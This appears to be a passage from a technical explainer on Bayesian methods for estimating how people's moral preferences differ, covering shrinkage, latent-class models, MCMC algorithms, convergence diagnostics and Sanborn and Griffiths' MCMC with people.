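If each person's weights are estimated only from their own answers, a plot of the estimates will show more variation than there is in the population, because the estimates contain both real differences and noise. Suppose the true weights for some feature have a variance of 1, and each person's estimate has an error variance of 3. The estimates then have a variance of 1 + 3 = 4.

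Partial pooling, which the previous section applied to demographic cells, moves each raw estimate towards the group average. The right amount depends on how much of the variance is real:

pooled estimate = average + [1 / (1 + 3)] × (raw estimate − average)

Each person keeps only a quarter of their distance from the average. The variance of the pooled estimates is therefore 0.25² × 4 = 0.25, a quarter of the true value. If the average weight is 0.5 and the distributions are normal, the error changes the apparent size of the minority with a negative weight:

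| Method | Variance | People with a negative weight |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1 | 31% |
| Raw individual estimates | 4 | 40% |
| Pooled individual estimates | 0.25 | 16% |

Each pooled estimate is still the best single guess for that person, as measured by average squared error. But treating the estimates as the weights themselves understates how much people differ, because it leaves out the posterior variance of 0.75 in each person's weight. Adding this to the variance of 0.25 between the estimates gives the true variance of 1. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) calls the missing spread hierarchical shrinkage, and traces the proof to Louis (1984) for normal models and Ghosh (1992) for more general ones.

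The spread of moral preferences should therefore come from the group-level variance in Σ. Another sound method is to compute the spread within each posterior draw, which is one complete guess at every unknown, and then average across draws. *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (2026) does this, and warns that averaging each unit's draws first would give the spread of the pooled estimates.

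Researchers can also rescale the raw estimates. *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains* (2023), a study of how store managers handle inventory, multiplies each estimate's distance from the average by the square root of the share of the variance that is real. In the example, this square root is √0.25 = 0.5, so the variance of the rescaled estimates is 0.5² × 4 = 1, which equals the real variance.

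Rescaled estimates can have the right variance but the wrong shape. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) shows that they match the true distribution only if that distribution is close to normal or the noise is small. Suppose half the population has a weight of 1 and the other half −1, again with an error variance of 3. Rescaling centres the two halves on 0.5 and −0.5, each with noise that has a standard deviation of about 0.87. The rescaled estimates have the correct variance of 1, but their distribution has a single peak at 0, even though everyone's true weight is either 1 or −1.

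### One normal curve and two camps

A hierarchical model that assumes a normal distribution has the same weakness. Suppose half of a population has a weight of +2 for youth and the other half −2, and everyone answers eight questions in which the two options differ by one unit of this feature. The normal distribution that best fits the answers of a large number of such people has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.9. It puts about 27% of the population between −1 and 1, and another 30% above 3 or below −3. In reality nobody is in either range, so a policymaker who relied on this estimate would wrongly conclude that the population has a large moderate centre and large extremes.

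If the camps are unequal, most of the error falls on the smaller one. Suppose 90% of people have a weight of 1 on a feature, 10% have a weight of −3, and each person's own estimate has an error variance of 3. The average weight is 0.6 and the true variance is 1.44, so pooling under a normal model keeps about a third of each person's distance from the average. A typical member of the minority gets an estimated weight of −0.57. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that person would choose an option with one more unit of the feature about 5% of the time, but the estimate implies 36%. For the majority, the true figure is 73% and the estimate implies 67%.

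*From Individual Trajectories to Population Densities* (2026) describes the same trade-off in biology. Pooling can improve the estimate of the population distribution, but it fits individuals far from the average less well. The study therefore uses raw estimates to describe individuals and pooled estimates only for the population. With only a handful of yes-or-no answers per person, raw estimates are rarely good enough to describe individuals. For example, if someone always chooses the younger group, the raw estimate of their weight on age is infinite.

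More data per person can outweigh a wrong assumption about the distribution's shape. In a simulation about neighbourhoods, *Posterior Average Effects* (2019) assumed a normal distribution when the true one was strongly skewed. When the estimates kept on average 62% of their distance from the centre, the estimated distribution was more skewed than a normal curve but still far from the truth. At 90%, it matched the true shape very well. Moving from the 25% in the earlier example to 90% would require reducing the error variance from 3 to about 0.11, which takes roughly 27 times as many answers per person.

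### Latent classes

A researcher who expects distinct camps can build them into the model. A latent-class model assumes that the population consists of a few classes, that everyone in a class has the same weights, and that nobody knows in advance who belongs to which. The researcher estimates each class's weights and share together. The probability of one person's answers is

P(answers) = Σ share(c) × P(answers | weights of class c)

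where the sum runs over the classes c. The rescue boat's numbers-first and child-first groups are two such classes, and each answer changes the probability that a person belongs to one or the other. Before answering, a random person has a 30% chance of being child-first. If they choose to save the child, the chance rises to (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.27), or about 60%. If they make the same choice three times, it rises to about 95%.

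Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, used latent classes to give an AI system a form of moral uncertainty, in which its confidence in a moral outlook equals the share of people who hold it. Their data came from 99 Dutch car commuters, who each supported or opposed 16 transport policies. A policy could raise or lower car tax by 300 euros a year, commuting time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year. The weights below are for an increase in each:

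| Class | Share | Tax | Travel time | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially driven | 14% | −2.56 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.56 |
| Want-it-all | 65% | −0.97 | −0.33 | −1.92 | −1.41 |
| Efficient | 22% | −1.02 | −1.72 | −0.75 | −0.36 |
| Everyone in one class | 100% | −0.98 | −0.52 | −1.11 | −0.79 |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) If a policy raises the tax but reduces travel time, injuries and deaths, its consequences have a total utility of about +1.4 in a model that puts everyone in one class. In the three-class model, the total is +2.7 for the want-it-all class and +1.8 for the efficient class, but −1.7 for the financially driven class, whose dissent the one-class model does not show.

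These classes are less certain than their names make them sound. The smallest corresponds to about 14 people. Martinho and colleagues describe its members as caring only about tax, because the other weights are not statistically significant. But the weight for deaths is −0.56 with a standard error of 0.30, so the data are also compatible with considerable concern about deaths.

The number of classes was also partly a matter of judgement. Martinho and colleagues compared models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as fit improves and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. It fell from 1,479 for one class to 1,370 for three and 1,361 for four. They still chose three, because a fourth class improved the fit only modestly and more classes would have been hard to interpret. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), which studied preferences for ethical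 principles in AI systems across countries, used the BIC to choose four classes. In that study too, the researchers supplied the descriptive labels.

A latent-class model can fit best with several classes even when the population has no distinct groups. If people's weights vary smoothly, the model approximates the smooth distribution with a few clusters, and several clusters will usually fit better than one. Someone who reads "65% of people are want-it-alls" may picture a group with a clear boundary, but the model can only represent differences in people's weights as separate classes.

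The shape of the distribution also matters more for some uses than for others. Martinho and colleagues averaged the three classes' utilities, weighted by their shares, and compared the result with the one-class model on 5,000 random pairs of policies. The two methods gave different choices for only 85 pairs. Averaging discards most of what the classes add, so a rough model may be enough for a developer who wants only the average. A developer who wants to know how many people would object to a policy needs the classes or some other accurate description of how people differ.

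### Letting the number of classes vary

If the number of classes is fixed, a researcher can use a Dirichlet distribution as the prior for their shares. It assigns a probability to every list of shares that adds up to 100%. A Dirichlet process mixture instead lets the number of classes grow with the data. Statisticians call such models non-parametric because they do not fix the number of parameters in advance. In one description of the model, respondents arrive one at a time, and each joins an existing class with a probability proportional to its size or starts a new one with a probability proportional to a number called α. Each class can also have its own normal distribution, so its members differ somewhat.

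This flexibility still involves assumptions. With α = 1, the prior implies an average of about five classes among 99 people and a 50% chance that any two people share a class. With α = 5, it implies about 16 classes and a 17% chance. When each person has given only a few answers, these assumptions can change the result considerably. *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures* therefore sets the prior by considering the number of classes and their sizes together, and reports how far the estimated distribution moves under five different priors. A separate problem is that the answers may not contain enough information to recover a mixture at all.

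### Grouping scenarios instead of people

In *Morality is Contextual* (December 2025), Morlat, Nahon and colleagues also let the number of clusters vary, but they clustered scenarios. They wrote 300 short scenarios about six kinds of action, including stealing, lying out of self-interest and euthanasia. They split 101 participants into six groups and gave each group 50 scenarios. For each scenario, participants could blame the action, support it or remain neutral.

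For each kind of action, the algorithm goes through the scenarios one at a time and compares each scenario's answer distribution with the average distribution of each existing cluster, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. If the closest cluster is within 0.12, the scenario joins it. Otherwise, the scenario starts a new cluster. A separate step merges clusters that have become very similar. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn at night. About 18% of participants blamed him, 24% were neutral and 59% supported him. The scenario joined a cluster whose averages for those answers were 8%, 33% and 59%, because the divergence was only about 0.06.

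Those percentages match the answers of just 17 people, about the size of each group. With 17 answers and three options, chance alone produces an average divergence of about 0.06, half the threshold. About one scenario in eight would be left out of the cluster it belongs to by chance, though the merging step can correct some of these errors. Morlat and colleagues tested the algorithm on noisy samples from a single artificial distribution, and it correctly found one cluster.

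They then had language models extract features of the scenarios, such as whether a patient had given explicit consent, and used these to predict each scenario's cluster. The predictions matched the most common human judgement about 60% of the time. When the same language models judged the scenarios directly, they matched it about 30% of the time, which is no better than picking one of three options at random. The test checks only the most common judgement and not the rest of the distribution, so a system that predicts a 51% majority for an answer scores the same on that scenario as one that predicts unanimity.

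A cluster of scenarios shows when people's judgements change, but not which people disagree. If half the participants blame the thief in each of ten scenarios, it could be the same half every time or a different half in each. A hierarchical model can distinguish these cases because it links each person's answers across questions. Its usual weakness, which Morlat and colleagues address, is the assumption that a person's weights stay the same in every context.

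### Checking the assumed shape

A posterior predictive check tests whether a fitted model could plausibly have produced the data. It has four steps:

1. Draw one set of values for the unknowns from the posterior.
2. Use them to simulate new answers from the same number of people to the same questions.
3. Calculate a summary of the simulated answers, and repeat the process many times.
4. See whether the same summary of the real answers falls within the simulated range.

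Whether a check detects a poorly fitting model depends on which summary of the data it compares. In the earlier example, half the people have a weight of +2 for youth and half have −2. If a researcher fits a single normal distribution to eight answers from each of 1,000 people, the overall share of answers favouring the younger group is 50% in both the real and the simulated data, so comparing that share does not reveal the poor fit.

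A better summary is the number of people whose eight answers split 4–4 or 5–3. People with weights close to zero often answer this way, and the fitted normal distribution includes many of them, so each simulation contains about 200 people with these splits, while the real data contain about 60. The simulated count varies by only about 13 either way, so the normal distribution is clearly wrong. The researcher could then try a model with two classes, which would reproduce the count of 60.

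A normal distribution can fail this check only if each person answers at least three comparable questions, and a researcher needs considerably more answers per person to detect anything subtler than a population split in two. In a single Moral Machine session, each person answers two questions about age. If we ignore the questions' other differences, we learn only how often people spare the younger group and how many people answer both questions the same way. A researcher can match both figures exactly by adjusting the normal distribution's average and variance, even if the population consists of two opposed camps.

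## How does Markov chain Monte Carlo compute the estimate, and when does it fail?

The previous section used draws from the posterior, each a complete guess at every unknown, to measure disagreement and to check a model's shape. Producing such draws is difficult. For any guess, the four factors in Kim and colleagues' model multiply to a number that is only proportional to the guess's probability. To get the probability itself, a researcher would have to divide by the total over all possible guesses, called the normalising constant:

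P(answers) = ∫∫ { Π ∫ P(answers of i | w(i)) × P(w(i) | m, Σ) dw(i) } × P(m | Σ) × P(Σ) dm dΣ

The product runs over the respondents, and each inner integral is over every list of weights respondent i might have. The integrand is a product of Bradley-Terry curves and a normal curve, and its integral has no exact formula. Adding up values on a grid is impractical too, because even with only ten values for each of the 1,971 unknowns in the Danish example, the grid would have 10^1971 points.

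*Sampling the Funnel* (Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida, 2026) describes the usual way around this problem. Researchers mostly want averages over the posterior, such as the expected weight on age, and they can estimate these from random draws. With N independent draws, the estimate has an error variance of σ²/N, where σ² is the posterior variance of the quantity being averaged. This formula holds however many unknowns the model has. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces draws without needing the normalising constant, but the draws are not independent.

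### The Metropolis algorithm

A Markov chain is a sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it. The Metropolis algorithm, which physicists published in 1953, builds one as follows:

1. Start from any guess that the posterior allows.
2. Propose a nearby guess at random, with the same chance of proposing B from A as A from B.
3. Divide the posterior at the proposed guess by the posterior at the current one. The normalising constant cancels.
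4. If this ratio is 1 or more, move. If it is less than 1, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay and count the current guess again.
5. Repeat many times, and discard the early steps, which still depend on the starting point.

A later version, Metropolis-Hastings, corrects the ratio when the proposals are not symmetric. A computer decides whether the chain moves at each step, whereas in experiments such as Harrison and colleagues', people's choices determine this.

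As an illustration, suppose that 7 of 10 people approve of an action, and a researcher wants to know the share p of the population that approves. With a flat prior, which treats every share as equally plausible beforehand, the posterior is proportional to p⁷(1 − p)³. To keep the arithmetic small, let p take only the values 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and let each proposal be 0.1 or 0.2 higher or lower, with equal chances. For a move from 0.5 to 0.6, the ratio is (0.6⁷ × 0.4³) / (0.5⁷ × 0.5³) = 1.83, so the chain always accepts it. For a move from 0.6 to 0.8 the ratio is 0.94, so the chain accepts it 94% of the time. In the long run, it divides its time like this:

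| Approving share | 0.3 or less | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps | 1.1% | 4.7% | 12.9% | 23.6% | 29.3% | 22.1% | 6.3% |

These proportions persist because the chain moves between any two values equally often in each direction, a property called detailed balance. For example, the chain is at 0.6 for 23.6% of the steps, proposes 0.8 a quarter of the time and accepts 94% of those proposals, so 5.5% of all steps go from 0.6 to 0.8. It is at 0.8 for 22.1% of the steps, proposes 0.6 a quarter of the time and always accepts, so 5.5% of all steps also go from 0.8 to 0.6. The chain's stationary distribution is one that further steps leave unchanged, and the algorithm makes it equal to the target distribution, here the posterior for p. The chain approaches this distribution from any starting point, provided it can reach every value and doesn't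 move in a fixed cycle.

The values in the table average 0.667. This example is simple enough to solve exactly. Without the restriction to tenths, the posterior mean is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), which is also 0.667.

Choosing a good size for the proposed moves is harder in larger models. If the algorithm changes 1,971 numbers at random, a large change almost always leads to an implausible guess, and a small one hardly moves the chain. For an idealised target whose unknowns are independent and alike, Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida report the theoretical result that the best proposals are accepted only about 23% of the time. In the same setting, the computing work grows with the square of the number of unknowns.

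### Gibbs sampling and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Gibbs sampling updates one group of unknowns at a time and never rejects a move. In a hierarchical preference model, it first draws new weights for each person from the distribution of those weights given the person's answers and the current m and Σ. It then draws a new m given everyone's weights, then a new Σ, and repeats the cycle.

This requires drawing from each of these conditional distributions, and the Bradley-Terry rule makes the distribution of a person's weights hard to draw from directly. A researcher can use a Metropolis step for that part, or add artificial unknowns that make the conditional distributions simpler. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) credits Caron and Doucet (2012) with a method of the second kind for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry rule to rankings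 of several options.

Gibbs sampling is slow when unknowns are strongly correlated. If people's weights on infants and on pregnant women nearly always rise together, the algorithm can change one only slightly while the other is held fixed. For two normally distributed unknowns with a correlation of 0.8, it needs about 5 rounds of updates to produce as much information as one independent draw. At a correlation of 0.99, it needs about 100.

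Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) changes all the unknowns together, and uses the slope of the posterior to choose the direction. Picture minus the logarithm of the posterior as the height of a landscape, so that plausible guesses lie in valleys. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Give the current guess a random momentum, as if flicking a ball.
2. Simulate the ball's frictionless path in many small steps, using the slope of the landscape to update its momentum.
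3. Compare the ball's total energy, which is its height plus its energy of motion, at the two ends of the path. Accept the end point with probability min(1, exp(−increase in energy)).

A perfect simulation would conserve energy, so the algorithm would accept every proposal, however distant. In practice, simulating in small steps introduces errors, and the acceptance rule corrects for them.

HMC suits models with many correlated weights because correlations form long, narrow valleys, and the ball travels along them instead of bumping into their sides. For the same idealised target, a hundredfold increase in the number of unknowns multiplies the work by about 10,000 for random-walk Metropolis and by about 316 for HMC. But HMC needs the slope in every direction, which Stan, a widely used free program, calculates automatically. Stan uses a variant of HMC called the No-U-Turn Sampler, which ends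 each path when the ball starts to turn back.

HMC also requires continuous unknowns, but a person's class in a latent-class model is discrete. Researchers can sum over the possible classes, as in the formula for the probability of one person's answers, so that HMC samples only the class shares and weights.

### Too few draws and too few people

Neighbouring states of a chain resemble each other, so 10,000 of them contain less information than 10,000 independent draws. The effective sample size (ESS) measures how much less:

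ESS = N / (1 + 2 × the sum of the correlations between draws 1, 2, 3, … steps apart)

If these correlations are 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, their sum is 9, and 10,000 draws estimate the average about as precisely as 526 independent draws would. The simulation error of an estimated average, called the Monte Carlo standard error, is the posterior standard deviation divided by √ESS. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend an ESS of at least 400. They also advise checking the ESS separately for the extremes of the distribution, where it is often lower. A researcher who reports a range for the size of a minority relies on those extremes.

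More computing reduces simulation error, but it can't replace missing respondents. The approval example shows the difference:

| People asked | Effective draws | Simulation error | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 0.007 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 40,000 | 0.0007 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 (700 approve) | 400 | 0.0007 | 0.014 |

If ten people were asked, taking a hundred times as many draws from the posterior gives a more precise estimate of its average. The population's approval rate remains as uncertain as before, because only asking more people can reduce that uncertainty.

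Neither of the last two columns shows the error caused by unrepresentative respondents. If the respondents were unusually approving, running a longer chain would bring the estimate closer to the wrong figure.

### Chains stuck in one camp

An MCMC chain moves from one guess about the population to another, and it has trouble when the posterior has separate peaks with implausible guesses between them. A divided population doesn't by itself cause this problem, because a single guess can include both camps.

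Suppose a model contains two equally large camps, whose weights on youth cluster around +2 and −2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A respondent answers two questions about age, choosing the younger group once and the older group once. By symmetry, this person is equally likely to belong to either camp. The posterior for their weight peaks near +1.8 and −1.8, and is about 670 times lower at zero. A Metropolis chain with small steps can stay on one side for thousands of iterations, which makes the person appear certain to belong to one camp. HMC can also get stuck. As Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida explain, its paths conserve energy, so a path can't cross the low-probability region between the peaks unless its initial momentum gives it enough energy.

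A single stuck chain can look perfectly stable, so researchers run several from widely separated starting points and compare them. The standard comparison is R-hat:

R-hat = √(V / W)

W is the average variance within a chain, and V is an estimate of the total variance, including differences between the chains' averages. If all the chains are sampling the same distribution, R-hat is close to 1. If two of four chains settle near +1.8 and two near −1.8, it is about 4. Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains and an R-hat below 1.01, much stricter than the traditional limit of 1.1. They split each chain in half before calculating R-hat, so a chain that is still drifting also raises it. They note that when chains are stuck in different peaks, their estimate of the ESS falls to roughly the number of peaks found, which is about two here.

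The older form of R-hat can miss a chain that covers too narrow a range. In one of the researchers' simulations, one of four chains had only a third of the others' variance. The older form did not detect the problem, but their revised version did, by also comparing how far draws lie from the median.

No version of R̂ can detect a peak that every chain misses. If each chain's random starting point has a 10% chance of leading to a smaller peak, all four chains will miss that peak about 66% of the time. *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a version that examines each part of the distribution separately, and calls the diagnosis of convergence "an essentially unsolved problem".

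Merging the stuck chains doesn't fix the estimate either. If the respondent had chosen the younger group both times, their chance of belonging to the +2 camp would be about 97%. With two chains stuck on each side, the merged draws would still give 50%, because that figure depends only on where the chains started.

If there are only a few known camps, the researcher can avoid the problem by directly calculating each person's chance of belonging to each camp, as in the rescue-boat example. Tempering is a more general remedy that runs extra chains on flattened versions of the posterior and lets the chains exchange states. Raising the posterior to the power of a quarter reduces the factor of 670 to about 5, which a chain can cross easily. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida warn that to use tempering or its alternatives, researchers need either to know in advance where the peaks are or to add a separate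 training stage.

### Label switching

Latent-class models always have several peaks, because the numbering of the classes is arbitrary. Calling the numbers-first people class 1 and the child-first people class 2 fits the answers as well as the reverse. With three classes there are six equivalent numberings, and with five there are 120. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem* (Jasra, Holmes and Stephens, 2005) traces the difficulty to priors that are the same for every class, which leave nothing in the model to distinguish one numbering from another.

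Label switching occurs when a chain moves from one numbering of the classes to another during a run. In the rescue-boat population, the two classes' true extra weights for a child are 0 and 4. If a chain spends half its time in each numbering, both classes get an average share of 50% and an average extra weight of 2, a weight that nobody in the population gives. A researcher who reads only the averages would conclude that there is one moderate group, although every draw describes the two classes correctly.

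If the chains number the classes differently and never switch labels, R-hat is high even though the chains agree about the population. Label switching does not prove that a chain is mixing adequately, although *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* (2015) treats it as proof. A chain can repeatedly swap the labels of two classes and still miss a different division of the population that fits equally well.

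The usual remedy is to renumber the classes in each draw after the run, so that each number refers to the same class in every draw. The software in *label.switching* (Papastamoulis, 2015) offers eight algorithms for this, and *Relabelling Algorithms for Large Dataset Mixture Models* (2014) focuses on methods fast enough for large datasets. A simple rule, such as always calling the largest class number 1, works for shares of 70% and 30% but fails when the shares are nearly equal.

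*Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units* (Egidi, Pappadà and colleagues, 2015) points out that researchers can ignore the labels if the quantity they want doesn't depend on them. For example, under either numbering, 53% of the population would save the two adults, and 30% have an extra weight above 2 for a child. Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by computing such quantities within each draw and then averaging across draws.

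### Funnels

When each person gives only a few answers, the data may fit either wide disagreement or near-unanimity. Let τ be the standard deviation of people's weights on one feature. If τ is 1, a person's weight can plausibly lie anywhere within a unit or two of the average, but if τ is 0.01, it has to lie within a few hundredths. A plot of the plausible weights against τ is shaped like a funnel, wide where people disagree and narrow where they agree.

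Betancourt and Girolami (2013), in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models*, explain that the funnel's neck has a high density but a small volume, while its mouth has a low density but a large volume, so both can contain a substantial part of the probability. Steps that suit the mouth are far too large for the neck, but a chain with steps small enough for the neck takes a very long time to cross the mouth. If a chain stays out of the neck, it misses the guesses in which people nearly agree, and its estimate of moral disagreement is too high. R-hat can still look satisfactory if every chain misses the neck.

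In HMC, a more specific warning sign is a divergence, which the software records when the steps are too large for the local curvature and the simulated ball's energy changes sharply as a result. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida suggest plotting the divergences against τ, because in a funnel they cluster at low values. Smaller steps may remove them but require more computation.

A better remedy is usually to rewrite the model. In the centred form, the algorithm samples each person's weight directly:

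w(i) ~ Normal(m, τ²)

In the non-centred form, it samples a standardised deviation z(i) and calculates the weight from it:

z(i) ~ Normal(0, 1), w(i) = m + τ × z(i)

Both forms describe the same population, but in the second, the range of plausible z(i) values does not depend on τ. The prior therefore no longer has a funnel shape.

Betancourt and Girolami compared the two forms on simulated data with 800 groups, one noisy measurement per group, a true τ of 3 and a measurement error of 10. With so much noise, partial pooling keeps only about 8% of each measurement's distance from the average. The table gives the computing time in seconds for each effective draw:

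| Algorithm | Centred | Non-centred |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolis | 1,220 | 1.44 |
| Gibbs (with Metropolis steps) | 297 | 1.95 |
| HMC | 16.2 | 0.029 |

For 400 effective draws, centred Metropolis would take more than five days and non-centred HMC about 12 seconds. Computers have become faster since 2013, and the test used numerical measurements instead of choices, so these times won't apply to a moral survey. But whether the model was centred or non-centred affected the speed at least as much as the algorithm did.

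The non-centred form isn't always better. When a person has given many answers, those answers determine w(i), so z(i) has to change whenever τ does, which brings the funnel back. A dataset with both one-time visitors and enthusiasts may need a different form for each. HMC can also adapt to the local shape of the posterior. *Adaptive Riemannian Manifold Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Hierarchical Metric* (2026) shows how such an adjustment can reproduce the motion of the non-centred form, but Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida caution that methods of this family can require a prohibitive amount of computation in large models.

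They also recommend testing the whole procedure on simulated data before trusting it. In simulation-based calibration, the researcher draws a true value from the prior, simulates answers, fits the model and records where the true value ranks among the posterior draws. If the procedure works, every rank should be equally common over many repetitions. If the true τ too often ranks below nearly all the draws, the procedure overestimates disagreement.

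### Millions of respondents

A model with 18 weights for each of the Moral Machine's 2.3 million visitors would have more than 41 million unknowns. Four HMC chains with 2,000 iterations each and ten small steps per iteration would go through all 39.61 million answers 80,000 times, calculating about 3 trillion choice probabilities. Storing 1,000 draws of everyone's weights would take about 330 gigabytes.

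Running more chains in parallel is only a partial solution. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida note that it reduces random simulation error, but every chain needs its own warm-up, and any bias from the starting points remains. A thousand short chains can therefore give an estimate that is precise but wrong. Dividing the respondents among processors works better. Each processor calculates its part of the slope, and the parts add up to exactly the slope that one machine would have found, so the target distribution doesn't change. Splitting the respondents into separate analyses and merging the posteriors afterwards is also fast, but the merging adds its own error.

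Researchers often don't need data from every visitor, because a random sample of 10,000 gives percentages with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. The full dataset matters mainly for small countries and rare combinations of characteristics.

Another option is to remove the individual weights from the sampling. A Laplace approximation replaces each person's part of the posterior with a normal curve around its peak, so the researcher can integrate over that person's weights by formula. HMC then samples only the 189 numbers in m and Σ, however many people took part. The approximation tends to be least accurate when each person gives only a few yes-or-no answers, as is usual in moral surveys.

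Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The researcher chooses a family of simple distributions, often normal ones, and the algorithm searches for the member closest to the posterior, usually by Kullback-Leibler divergence. This can be much faster than MCMC, and it can process the data in small batches. Its error comes from the chosen family, so more computing doesn't remove it. If two weights have a correlation of 0.8 in the posterior and the family treats them as independent, the estimated standard deviations are 60% as large as the true ones. If the posterior has two separate peaks, a single normal distribution may cover only one. *Model-Informed Flows for Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows that even a normal distribution with correlations fits a funnel poorly, and that the non-centred form helps here too.

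Moment methods need even less computation. They set the model's parameters so that its predictions match a few averages in the data. For example, let q be a person's chance of choosing the younger group, and suppose everyone answers two comparable questions about age. The average of q is the share of answers that favour the younger group, say 70%. The average of q² is the share of people who favour the younger group both times, say 55%. The variance of q is then 0.55 − 0.70² = 0.06, so the standard deviation is about 24 percentage points. If everyone had the same q, only 49% would have chosen the younger group twice. The calculation takes one pass through the data and doesn't assume a normal distribution.

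Using only two averages loses information, such as whether the distribution of preferences has one peak or two. In a small sample, the estimated variance can even be negative. Fang and colleagues describe a related shortcut that splits each ranking into pairs and treats the pairs as separate answers. A participant who ranks four chatbot responses, as in OpenAI's exercise, supplies six pairs. These pairs aren't independent, so standard errors calculated as if they were can be wrong.

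For a very large survey, a researcher can fit the whole dataset with variational inference, then run both variational inference and MCMC on a random sample of a few thousand people. If variational inference gives a much smaller spread of weights than MCMC on that sample, its estimate for the full dataset probably understates disagreement too.

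## Can people's own choices drive the sampling?

In an ordinary survey, people answer first and a computer runs the Markov chain afterwards. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (2007), Sanborn and Griffiths combined the two stages by having each answer determine where the chain moves, and therefore what the next question is. The chain's states are things a person can judge, such as colours, faces or policies, rather than guesses about a population's weights.

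When people's choices drive the sampling, the researcher doesn't have to decide which features matter or fit a model to the answers. The questions also concentrate on items that people rate highly, whereas most items drawn at random from a large space would be poor. But the target distribution is a density over items, not the share of the population that holds each preference type, and the two can differ greatly when people disagree.

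### From a choice to an acceptance rule

Each step of the procedure works like this:

1. The computer takes the current item, x, and proposes another, x*, with the same chance of proposing x* from x as x from x*.
2. The person sees both, without knowing which is which, and picks the one that better fits a criterion, such as "morally better".
3. The chosen item becomes the current one, and the computer records it.

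Let p(x) be a positive number that measures how well item x fits the criterion. Suppose the person chooses the proposal with probability

P(choose x*) = p(x*) / (p(x*) + p(x))

Psychologists call this the ratio rule, or Luce's choice rule. It is the Bradley-Terry rule with utility equal to the logarithm of p, and also the Barker acceptance function, a 1965 alternative to the Metropolis acceptance rule.

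Like the Metropolis rule, it satisfies detailed balance. If the chain visits items in proportion to p, then, leaving aside the symmetric chance of the proposal, moves from x to x* occur at a rate of

p(x) × p(x*) / (p(x*) + p(x))

Swapping x and x* doesn't change this expression, so the stationary distribution is proportional to p. For example, if p is twice as high for policy A as for policy B, the person picks A two times in three. A chain with only these two policies then spends two thirds of its time at A.

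Why would anyone choose in these proportions? Sanborn and Griffiths imagine telling a person that one of two items belongs to a category c and the other comes from elsewhere. If either item is equally likely to be the member, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is x*:

p(x*|c) g(x) / [p(x*|c) g(x) + p(x|c) g(x*)]

Here g is the density of items from elsewhere. For two similar items, g is about the same and cancels, leaving the ratio rule. The person also has to match probabilities, picking an item with a 70% chance of being the member only 70% of the time, although always picking it would be right more often.

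Harrison and colleagues derive the same formula without assuming that odd habit. They use the random utility model behind the Bradley-Terry rule, in which the person always picks whichever item seems better at that moment. Their approach also covers criteria that don't define a category, such as how pleasant a chord is or how acceptable a policy is.

There is a little evidence that people's moral preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* tested this in 28 people. Each person's choices were compatible with noisy reports of a single transitive preference, but a model with tighter limits on the error rates performed poorly. The ratio rule requires more than transitivity, because it ties every error rate to an exact difference in utility.

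### The unknown exponent

Some people choose more decisively than the ratio rule predicts. A common extension raises each term to a power γ:

P(choose x*) = p(x*)^γ / (p(x*)^γ + p(x)^γ)

By the same argument as before, the chain now visits items in proportion to p(x)^γ. If p is a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation s, then

p(x)^γ ∝ exp(−γ(x − m)² / 2s²)

This is a normal curve with the same mean and a standard deviation of s/√γ. A γ of 4 therefore halves the standard deviation.

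Suppose one person thinks that about 40% of a health budget should go to children, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and chooses with a γ of 4. Another also favours 40%, but has a standard deviation of 5 points and follows the plain ratio rule (γ = 1). Their chains have identical distributions because p and γ affect choices only through p^γ, so neither longer chains nor repeated questions would tell the two people apart. A researcher can still recover the peaks and the order of the items, but can't tell how much variation a person would accept without knowing how decisively that person chooses.

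### A test with a known answer

Researchers can check the exponent only when they know p in advance, so Sanborn and Griffiths taught people a distribution. Their subjects learned to tell fish-farm fish from ocean fish by height. Ocean fish were equally likely to have any height within a range, while the heights of farm fish followed a normal distribution. Each of four groups learned a different normal distribution, with a mean of 3.66 or 4.72 cm and a standard deviation of 0.13 or 0.31 cm.

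The subjects then repeatedly chose which of two fish came from the farm. Neither actually did, because one was a chain's current state and the other was a proposed next state. Each subject's choices drove three interleaved chains, which started from widely separated heights. Subjects got further training in between so that they wouldn't forget the distribution.

The experiment recruited 50 people, and the analysis covers 40 of them. Of the other ten, one didn't finish, one had a chain that hit the edge of the permitted range, and eight had chains that failed to cross. The analysis dropped roughly the first 20 steps of each remaining chain and kept the other 60. The recovered means were close to the true ones. People who had learned the wider distribution produced wider samples, though this difference was only just statistically significant.

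The recovered standard deviations tended to be too large. Sanborn and Griffiths suggest that subjects misjudged heights slightly, or that γ was below 1. If the standard deviation of a person's samples were twice that of the fish they had learned about, a γ of 1/4 would explain the difference.

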